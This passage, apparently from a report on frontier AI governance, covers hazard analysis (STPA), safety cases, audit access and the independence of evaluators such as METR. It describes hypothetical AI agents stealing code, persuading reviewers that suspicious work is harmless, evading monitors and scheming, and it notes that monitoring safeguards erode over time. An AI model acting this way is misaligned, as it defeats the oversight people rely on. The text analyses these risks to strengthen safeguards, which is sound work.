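*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyses a design taken from a published sketch of a safety case. In this design, an AI agent runs experiments inside an AI company and has access to the company's secret code. The company does not know whether it can trust the agent, so it relies on monitoring software, human reviewers and an emergency shutdown. Mylius listed 18 hazards and traced the causes of four unsafe control actions in detail.

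In one scenario, staff detect an attempt to steal code but delay the shutdown because research managers want to finish urgent work and the security team lacks the authority to overrule them. In another, the agent persuades a human reviewer that suspicious work is harmless. A test of the model could not have found the first problem, which comes from the company's incentives and lines of authority. The original sketch had not made these causes explicit, but it was not meant to be complete, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. The study therefore supports adding STPA to informal brainstorming, but gives little reason to prefer it to those other methods.

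Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a coding agent used inside a typical frontier developer. They worked from public documents and assumed the developer already restricted the agent's access, monitored it and had people review its code. They combined STPA with two related methods, STECA and FRAM. STECA checks whether a plan gives every control action a responsible person and a source of feedback. FRAM looks for ways ordinary variation in people's work could add up to a dangerous result without anything failing.

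The check of published plans found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents described a power to pause or restrict a model but did not specify who held it. They named someone who could expand a model's use before an audit, but no one with the same power to reduce it. Developers may have filled these gaps without saying so publicly.

Using STPA, the researchers found ways an order to stop the agent could come too late, for example because a warning waits in a queue or the company's procedure for deciding is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described reviewing agents' work after a session ends. By then, other staff may already have added the agent's code to the company's software.

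The study of ordinary variation found several ways good safeguards can weaken over time. Staff grant exceptions to access rules, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and have more code to review without more reviewers. Each change may be reasonable, but the same pressures loosen all the safeguards together, so the safeguards stop compensating for one another. The model can also change overnight while the monitoring remains calibrated to the previous one. The agent's own explanation of its code may influence even a careful reviewer, and the tests it writes may gradually become the standard for judging its later work.

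Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of this happens at a real company. They say that other analysts would probably produce different diagrams and hazards, and they used language models to suggest some of the scenarios. They discarded two patterns, one of which was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. They did not rank the hazards by likelihood or severity because they had no operational data. A developer could test many of the findings against its own records, for instance by counting its exceptions to access rules and checking their age.

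### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument that the risk remaining from a system's hazards is acceptable for a particular use. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the idea in 1965, and other dangerous industries later adopted it. The payment company might claim that when its accounts department uses this version of the agent, a person checks every payment above $500 before the money leaves. The argument for this claim has three steps, each with its own evidence. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that would overturn a step.

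| Step in the argument | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment goes through the monitor | Testers tried every other known route to the bank and failed | An old email contains a company card number that the agent can use |
| The monitor releases a large payment only after a person approves that exact payment | Tests of the monitor in the configuration the company uses | The monitor lets payments through when it crashes |
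| Managers check what they approve | Managers caught all 60 forged invoices that testers planted among real ones | The forgeries were easy to spot, or arrived in a quiet week |

The argument shows what each piece of evidence can support. The 60 forgeries did not test payments that never reach a manager, which is why the case needs the first two steps. The result is also consistent with managers missing up to about 5% of forgeries, by the same 95% bound that applies to any clean test record. The company's claim about "every payment" is therefore too strong. It could claim a maximum error rate instead, or gather more evidence.

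Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The top claim is that the model cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that a model would need both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human expert to do this, and that tests show Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining the case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praise its clear structure and published tests but raise serious doubts about its premises.

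The reviewers looked for cases of severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases an ordinary mistake got past the usual controls, so a harmful change by an AI might get past them too. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the reviewers define severe harm as starting at losses of $1 billion. The CrowdStrike outage caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone.

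DeepMind's safety case also leaves basic facts about the system unclear. It does not specify whether "the model" includes its tools and safeguards, or whether "internal deployment" covers only DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Google published no hazard analysis with it. The reviewers add that the case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are trying to improve, so it should state what observations would invalidate it. They could not establish whether Google used the case to decide on the model's release, which would make the missing details matter much more, or wrote it only as research.

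### Criticism from established safety engineering

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York, criticises this whole type of safety case. It calls them "alignment safety cases", after the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Alignment researchers often justify using safety cases on the grounds that they have worked in aviation and nuclear power, but Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if AI developers borrow the name without the methods.

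Critics mainly object that alignment safety cases start too late. Many begin when a finished model is ready for release and argue from tests that found no serious problem. Aircraft manufacturers test their engines too, but their case for safety also rests on design decisions made throughout development. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) similarly describes normal practice as listing the hazards and routes to harm first, then often building the argument around them.

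Feakins and colleagues want developers to start a log of hazards early and keep it until they retire the system. Developers would remove each hazard if possible, reduce its risk if not, and name a person responsible for accepting any remaining risk. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, this could involve changing the training data, training the model to refuse, adding filters, and monitoring its use after release. The researchers also question definitions of harm that start at billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. A misaligned model can do lesser harm, for example by flattering users in ways that damage their mental health.

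The comparison with aircraft is limited because AI developers often cannot predict how a change in training will affect a model. Records of careful decisions therefore provide less assurance about a model than about an engine, and developers will still have to rely heavily on tests. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of safety engineering's quantitative methods may not work for such systems. They assembled their illustrative example of a better safety case from published research, so it does not show how well the approach would work for a developer with a real model and a release date.

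### Assessing use in context

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that making each component of a system safer may not reduce harm to people. Its example is Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people when the levees around New Orleans failed. The recovery included a $14.5 billion flood control system, but that does not repair the weakened public services and other failing infrastructure that also contributed to the deaths.

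AI developers can make the same mistake when they try to prevent harm by filtering a chatbot's outputs. People use chatbots in ways developers do not expect, including very long conversations that weaken the effect of safety training. Banning misuse in the terms of service does not solve this. Car manufacturers have to design for "ordinary abuse", meaning foreseeable misuse, even if a contract prohibits it.

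The essay recommends starting with a particular harm and mapping the technical and organisational factors that contribute to it. Organisations that use AI would assess their own uses and involve outside experts. In a test of the payment company's agent, rejecting a small supplier's genuine invoice would count as one error among thousands. By assessing how it uses the agent, the company might find that the supplier has nobody to call and may run out of money before anyone notices.

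Supporters of model-level safeguards reply that a developer can protect against misuse by many users with one change, which no individual customer could do. The payment company needs both approaches, because only the developer can train the model to resist instructions hidden in an invoice, and only the company can find out that its managers are overloaded or that its suppliers have no way to complain.

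### Internal audit

Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work. They report to the board, so the managers whose work they examine cannot easily suppress the findings. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, argues that an internal audit team could identify ineffective safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers.

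Internal auditors can examine everyday work that a model test leaves out. At the payment company, they could check how long managers had the invoice open for each of fifty approvals. At an AI developer, they could track the figures Carlucci and colleagues propose, including the share of agents' activity that is monitored, the time between an alert and a response, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. Repeated measurements would show whether safeguards are weakening, which developers cannot learn from a single test before release.

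In the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, few developers commit to internal audits, although some may have audit teams that their frameworks do not mention. Schuett warns that senior managers can gain control of an internal audit team, and that the team's value depends on its members' ability to recognise bad practice. The Knight essay cites the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who argues that company routines can filter out the information about risk that regulators want. Internal auditors may share those routines, so a company also needs external auditors.

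### Costs and evidence of effectiveness

Structural methods take skilled people a long time. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months for one model, and a developer might replace a model before such a review is finished. Some of the effort may also be wasted. Two of the reviewers tried a formal method of weighing the evidence and found that it helped them think, but they could not use the results directly.

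Mylius replies that a company can begin with the loss it fears most and reuse much of the control diagram when the system changes. In a pilot study at Google, two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of its services. They found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This suggests that useful results need not take much staff time, but the estimate was made in hindsight and concerns ordinary software. Thomas, the handbook's co-author, also co-wrote the account that Mylius cites.

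Language models could do some of this analysis, but someone would have to check them too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an AI tool for STPA and applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards included a call to the model that the tool never logged, a report sent out with unresolved errors, and a falsified system description that steered the analysis.

The results also depend on the analysts. Carlucci and colleagues respond that STPA and related methods make people's judgements visible so that others can challenge them, but this helps only if someone does. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026) describes a government-funded project in which talented, experienced engineers spent several years on an STPA analysis without getting the expected results. An influential insider who knew the method happened to prompt an audit, which compared the work with SAE J3307, an industry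 standard for carrying out STPA. Such a standard can reveal missing steps, but a team could follow every step and still overlook an important hazard.

A hazard analysis can become another document that nobody uses, as happened with the Nimrod. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers should focus on gathering evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risks, gathered throughout development. Mylius draws on Haddon-Cave's Nimrod review to argue that analysts should keep their work focused on action. In the payment company, the workload analysis would be worthwhile only if the finance director acted on it, for example by hiring another approver.

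It is harder to show that these methods reduce accidents. Leveson and Thomas state that across many comparisons, STPA always found every cause that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. But they developed and promote the method, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations instead of giving detailed results. A longer list of causes is also an imperfect measure of success, since some may be unimportant and engineers have to spend time on each one.

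The FAA sponsored a project to evaluate STPA. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) lists participants from the FAA, its European and Brazilian counterparts, NASA and the UN's aviation agency. Thomas also co-wrote an FAA technical report, *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (2024), so this work was not independent of the method's developers. Specialists can judge whether an analysis finds real problems, but their opinion doesn't show how many accidents it prevents.

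Measuring directly whether a method reduces serious accidents would take an enormous amount of data, because such accidents are rare. Suppose a type of system has one serious accident per 1,000 years of operation and a method halves this rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 47,000 years of operation with the method and as many without it. The same difficulty affects STPA's rivals, so the shortage of controlled evidence is a weak argument against STPA in particular.

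Engineers can still confirm that a particular change removes a hazard. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026) argues that hazard analysis can prevent whole classes of accidents even if nobody can predict every scenario. For example, giving connectors different shapes stops a technician from joining the wrong wires. Similarly, the payment company could cancel any card whose number the agent can read. It would not need accident statistics to know that the agent could no longer pay with that card.

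Researchers can also test a method on past incidents that the analysts have not been told about. Leveson and Thomas report that in some such cases only STPA found the cause of the accident. An AI developer could run the same test on its own incidents, with one team using STPA and another holding the developer's usual expert workshop. Mylius suggests a smaller trial, in which one or two people analyse a single threat, compare their findings with the company's existing list of hazards, and record how long the analysis took.

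## What independent auditors can see and who pays them

A company can run a thorough hazard analysis on its own system and still choose what to publish. An outside auditor can correct for this only if it has enough access to notice a problem and is free to report it. Developers of the most capable models largely control both the access and the freedom to report. Kalkar and colleagues observe that outside evaluations mostly happen when a developer invites or hires the evaluators, and that the developer sets the terms either way.

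### Four kinds of access

An auditor may see only a model's outputs, or may also get documents and interviews, some of the model's internal workings, or its full weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The table shows what an auditor of the payment agent could learn from each kind of access.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can reveal | What stays hidden |
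|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send the agent invoices and read its replies | Common errors, and abilities the agent displays | Whether customers use the same version and settings |
| Documents and staff | Read logs and internal reports; interview engineers and managers | People who can bypass the approval check; private figures that contradict public ones | Problems that nobody noticed or recorded |
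| Partial internals | Read the model's unedited reasoning, run probes on its activations, test it without its filters | Signs that the model recognises tests; abilities that the filters conceal | Anything outside the parts the company opened |
| Full weights | Retrain the model, alter its activations, repeat any test | Abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out; some hidden objectives | How people use the model; objectives the auditor's tools miss |

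Deeper access helps most when a clean result has two possible explanations. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. An auditor who sees only outputs can try other wordings, but one with the weights can also train the model to stop refusing and then check whether its answers are correct. This helps to show whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it and refuses to share it. Casper and colleagues argue for this kind of access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They also ask for "outside-the-box" access to a developer's documents, data and internal test results, because weights contain no information about how a company makes decisions. For example, the payment agent's weights would not show an auditor that its managers have 400 requests a day to approve.

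No single company holds all the evidence about a deployed system. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish "upstream" information about how a developer built a model from "downstream" information about how people use it. The payment company has the bank logs and the complaints from suppliers, but only the developer knows what changed in the latest version of the model. The authors cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data from its benefits software. The agency failed to give the state's auditor complete and timely data, which delayed later audits. The authors want the law to require developers to share upstream information with anyone officially checking a system built on their model.

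Developers have a legitimate reason to limit access, because an auditor's computers are another place from which someone could steal a model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most secret material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise information too sensitive to share, but then the auditor has to trust the summary.

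Somebody also has to decide when a company's refusal to share evidence is reasonable. In Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, the auditor lists the evidence it needs before testing starts, an oversight body checks that the list is proportionate, and an arbitrator settles disputes. If evidence is still missing, the auditor can report that it had too little to reach a conclusion. This removes an incentive to withhold information, as long as buyers and regulators do not treat "insufficient evidence" as a pass.

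### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits with the same favourable conclusion can deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much trust an audit deserves. The levels range from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that would withstand a company's attempts to deceive the auditor.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit covers | Could the company deceive the auditor? | Status in January 2026 |
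|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of one system | Yes | Best current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company | Yes, but less easily | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Few unchecked assumptions | All relevant systems, processes and risks | Only with difficulty | Not yet feasible |
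| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to rule out significant deception | All relevant systems, processes and risks | Not about anything that matters to the conclusion | Not yet feasible |

At the payment company, an AAL-1 auditor might test the agent on a copy the company had set up, and accept the company's word that the accounts department uses the same settings. At AAL-2, the auditor would check those settings in the company's records and interview the managers. An AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that the records were genuine and that the company was not running a second, undisclosed agent. Ruling out hidden systems is also the hardest part of verifying an agreement between states, which is one reason AAL-4 is not yet achievable.

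Findings can go out of date even at a high assurance level. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or people change how they use it. They want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when one of them fails. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance at regular intervals, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use software to monitor changes in settings.

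Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and would gain from more auditing. The levels rank audits by what the auditors were able to check, so an incompetent team could have AAL-2 access and still miss a problem.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR went well beyond testing a model's outputs and studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of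 its models, mostly to analyse the data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. In the main published measurement, scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

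Internal access affected the answer. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looked only at publicly released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump, but that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private accounts, because it read both the risk report Anthropic published in August and the unpublished version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it concluded that the published report understated the acceleration, and it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

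Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public wording was literally consistent with the private estimate, so readers who saw only the public version would have had no reason to question it.

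The difference matters because Anthropic's own safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. From the public version, Cotra judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, which the company had just told investors it "may imminently meet".

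Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Their agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them, and METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to weigh it. A second opinion would be especially useful here, but the redactions prevent other experts from giving one.

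Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggests that Congress should demand the full version. Brundage and colleagues propose a more routine solution, in which the public gets a redacted report and the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, gets the full one. A regulator who had read both versions could at least check that the redactions protected trade secrets and did not hide a serious risk.

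### Evaluators with a desk at the company

METR's assessment overlapped with a broader change in how developers deal with outsiders. In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to "embed" independent evaluators with employee-like access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

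Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun to give METR this access and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It stated that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is an awkward choice by the second criterion, because it formed a joint business group with Anthropic in 2025 to sell services built on Anthropic's models. Kalkar and colleagues would ban evaluators from selling advisory services to the companies they evaluate, as American law already bans financial auditors from selling many other services to their clients.

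The main dispute is over what the evaluators may publish. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR staff moved into Anthropic and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. These terms are better than the previous ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed another part of the August report for METR under an older agreement that let Anthropic block publication altogether, though it did not do so and made no redactions. Even an unused veto can influence a review if the reviewers leave out whatever they expect the company to reject.

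Gyges argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a research centre it shares with some of the companies' staff. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where living with or dating someone at the client would normally count as a conflict of interest. Anthropic can also end METR's access when it chooses, whereas a bank supervisor has legal authority over the bank.

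Some of METR's own disclosures support this criticism. Companies that took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could leave silently. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected the design of the pilot and some smaller judgements. It objected to relatively few redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

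On the other hand, METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other faults, the company had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and badly framed questions. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking the monitoring of internal AI agents at Anthropic and later, with a colleague from Redwood Research, at OpenAI. They found new weaknesses at both companies.

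METR's situation also shows that an evaluator can charge no fees and still depend on the company it assesses. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, and by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. A quarrel with Anthropic would not ruin METR financially, but it might end METR's access. An evaluator needs a legal right of access to be independent in that sense, and neither company's promise provides one.

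### Licensed verifiers and regulatory markets

Independent verification organisations are meant to give outside checks a legal basis. Several US states passed laws on such checks in 2026. Kalkar and colleagues' version works as follows.

1. The legislature decides which uses of AI need verification and which risks matter, and a separate body turns these decisions into standards.
2. An oversight body licenses verifiers for particular kinds of work. A licence to check AI tutors in schools would not cover cyberattack tests.
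3. The verifier records a plan that names the question, the version of the system and the evidence it needs. It then tests the system and interviews the people who build and run it.
4. The verifier reports what passed, what failed and what it could not assess. The company can fix the problems or dispute the findings, and the verifier tests any repairs.
5. The oversight body inspects some of the verifier's work, chosen partly at random. It can order new tests at the verifier's expense, stop giving it work or withdraw its licence.

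The idea comes largely from "regulatory markets", which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) and an earlier paper. They argue that governments cannot write detailed rules for AI fast enough and cannot easily hire the people who could. Governments would instead set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy services from one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find the cheapest effective methods. For the payment agent, a government might set a maximum rate of unauthorised payments. One regulator might require a person to approve large payments, and another might cap spending. A regulator whose clients exceeded the maximum rate would lose its licence.

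Hadfield and Clark would let the company choose its regulator, but Kalkar and colleagues oppose this because they expect companies to look for a lenient one. They cite the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid government-designated agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, which turned out not to reflect the risk of the mortgages behind the securities.

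In Hadfield and Clark's design, the government is supposed to prevent this by watching outcomes and revoking the licences of lenient regulators. That can work for unauthorised payments, which are frequent enough to count, but it works badly for rare disasters. Suppose a good verifier keeps serious accidents to one per 100 years of a developer's operation, while a lenient one allows three. Each oversees five developers for ten years, or 50 developer-years. The lenient verifier has a 22% chance (0.97⁵⁰) of a perfect record, and the good one has a 39% chance of at least one accident. A government that judged them by results alone would often misjudge them, so for catastrophic risks it also has to inspect how the verifiers work.

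### A randomised trial of auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for some plants, and they describe the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

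The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers then repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of the same plants, which the researchers called back-checks. In the second year, auditors could also earn more if their readings matched the back-checks.

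Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers that would pass. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come only from finding more honest people.

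The plants also reduced their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations across the pollutants measured. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk because the regulator reserved heavy penalties for extreme cases. More honest reporting therefore seems to have worked by making the existing threat of penalties credible. The trial tested the changes as a package, so its results don't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks.

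The lesson about incentives should apply to AI, because an evaluator who wants more work from a developer has the same reason to be lenient. Back-checks also apply where a second team can repeat the test, for example by trying to send $600 from the payment agent without approval and comparing results. But no instrument measures whether a model has a hidden objective the way an engineer can measure the smoke from a chimney. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature for the risk of losing control of AI, because companies rarely make claims precise enough to check and researchers have no settled methods for checking them. If two teams disagreed about such a risk, a regulator might be unable to tell which one had been lenient.

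Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing evaluators, as forensic laboratories do, by mixing simulated cases into their ordinary work. For example, an overseer could plant a known flaw in a system and record which teams find it. This would measure how well teams find that kind of flaw, even when nobody knows which flaws real systems have.

Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if someone else pays for the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods before people move between evaluators and developers, which address this problem but shrink an already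 small pool.

### Four remedies for the conflict of interest

Kalkar and colleagues would require companies to pay into a pooled fund in advance, on a sliding scale. A separate administrator would pay verifiers for completing agreed stages of work, whatever they found. It would also keep a reserve for repeating disputed tests, and neither the companies nor the original verifier could block a repeat. A voluntary fund offers less protection. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board that reviews its content decisions, but the board still needs further money from Meta to continue.

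Even compulsory fees can come with conditions. American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and in return the agency accepts deadlines that it negotiates with the industry. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Agency staff disputed the analysis. If three or four AI companies supplied most of a fund, they would have similar leverage over how quickly its verifiers had to work.

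**Assignment by the regulator.** A committee could match each verifier to a company, and the company could object only to a documented conflict of interest or lack of expertise. This prevents companies from shopping for lenient verifiers, but the committee needs several competent verifiers to choose from. If a country has ten licensed verifiers, of which three can test for biological weapons risks and two of those recently worked for the developer, the committee has one candidate left. Separate licences for each kind of work, which Kalkar and colleagues recommend for good reasons, make this problem worse.

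**Liability insurance.** An insurer that must pay for accidents has a financial reason to inspect carefully and charge unsafe companies more. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured for this reason. For AI, developers would first need to be liable for the harm and required to insure against it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to demand explicit cover when they buy frontier AI.

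However, an insurer cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion in damage, and the insurer's policy pays at most $1 billion. A safeguard that halves the chance saves the public $10 million a year on average but saves the insurer only $500,000. If the safeguard costs $2 million, the insurer has no reason to insist on it, even though the public would save more than that. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that developers pay for such risks before the worst happens. That works only if smaller accidents come first and somebody sues. Insurance therefore suits losses like the payment company's much better than it suits catastrophes.

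**Public inspectors.** Government inspectors do not need a company's permission or its fees, and the law can let them see everything that METR had to redact. Kalkar and colleagues mention the usual drawbacks of a government body, such as salary caps, budget cuts and political pressure. A more serious worry is that inspectors with full access and legal authority may not use them. Amodei offered bank supervisors as a model for embedded evaluators. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, about three times the number at similar banks. The supervisors had found many of the problems in time, but the Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, concluded that they had not acted forcefully enough.

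These remedies can be combined, because pooled fees and assignment protect the verifier's judgement, while public inspectors can see the confidential evidence and order changes. Public inspection is the hardest of the four to do without for the few companies at the frontier, where assignment offers little choice and insurers cover only part of the loss.

### One version, one use, and which harms

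Governments have to decide what a finding covers as well as who does the checking. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to one version and one use. They also want it to list the connected tools, the excluded uses, the people who make the final decisions, and anything the verifier left out. A finding about the payment agent might cover one version of the model, paying invoices in English, with a $500 limit. It would no longer apply if the company raised the limit or used the agent for payroll.

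Precise assessments take time. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, while Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at the leading laboratories. A study of that length tied to a single version could be out of date before anyone read it. Kalkar and colleagues propose continuing to monitor after release and repeating tests in proportion to what has changed, which is easier for the approval check in the payment company's bank software than for a retrained model.

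Some important facts also concern the company rather than a particular version of a model, such as the pace of Anthropic's research, which METR asked about, or who has the authority to stop a model. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation. The two positions are compatible if each finding is applied only to the version or organisation it is about.

Kalkar and colleagues also object that most American proposals concentrate on catastrophes. They cite a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. Under it, the government would act only on an imminent risk of an event, such as a biological or cyber attack, that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An agent that wrongly rejected the invoices of thousands of small suppliers would fall far below that threshold. They argue that the focus on catastrophe lets developers set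 the agenda for evaluation and neglects harms that are already common. Businesses, schools and patients would get little help in deciding whether a particular product suits them. Their own organisations specialise in evaluating AI in everyday use, so they would benefit from a wider mandate, just as frontier evaluators benefit from a narrow one.

Supporters of the narrow focus reply that courts and existing regulators already deal with ordinary harms. A rejected supplier can complain or sue, and the company can compensate it, but nobody can compensate the victims of a pandemic on the same terms, so checks for the worst risks have to happen before any harm occurs. People can also learn from repeated cases of common harms, while a catastrophe might give no warning. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and those examining hiring tools are unavailable to examine frontier models. A short list of extreme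 risks is also easier to agree on politically than a general duty to prevent harm.

The argument about scarce experts is convincing for specialists in biological weapons or hidden objectives, but checking a hiring tool takes different skills, such as statistics and knowledge of employment law. The claim that existing bodies already cover ordinary harms is weaker, because New York City has enforced its hiring law poorly. Brundage and colleagues take a middle position. They limit their audits to frontier developers but include unreliable behaviour, theft of user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm.

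## United States laws on safety frameworks and audits

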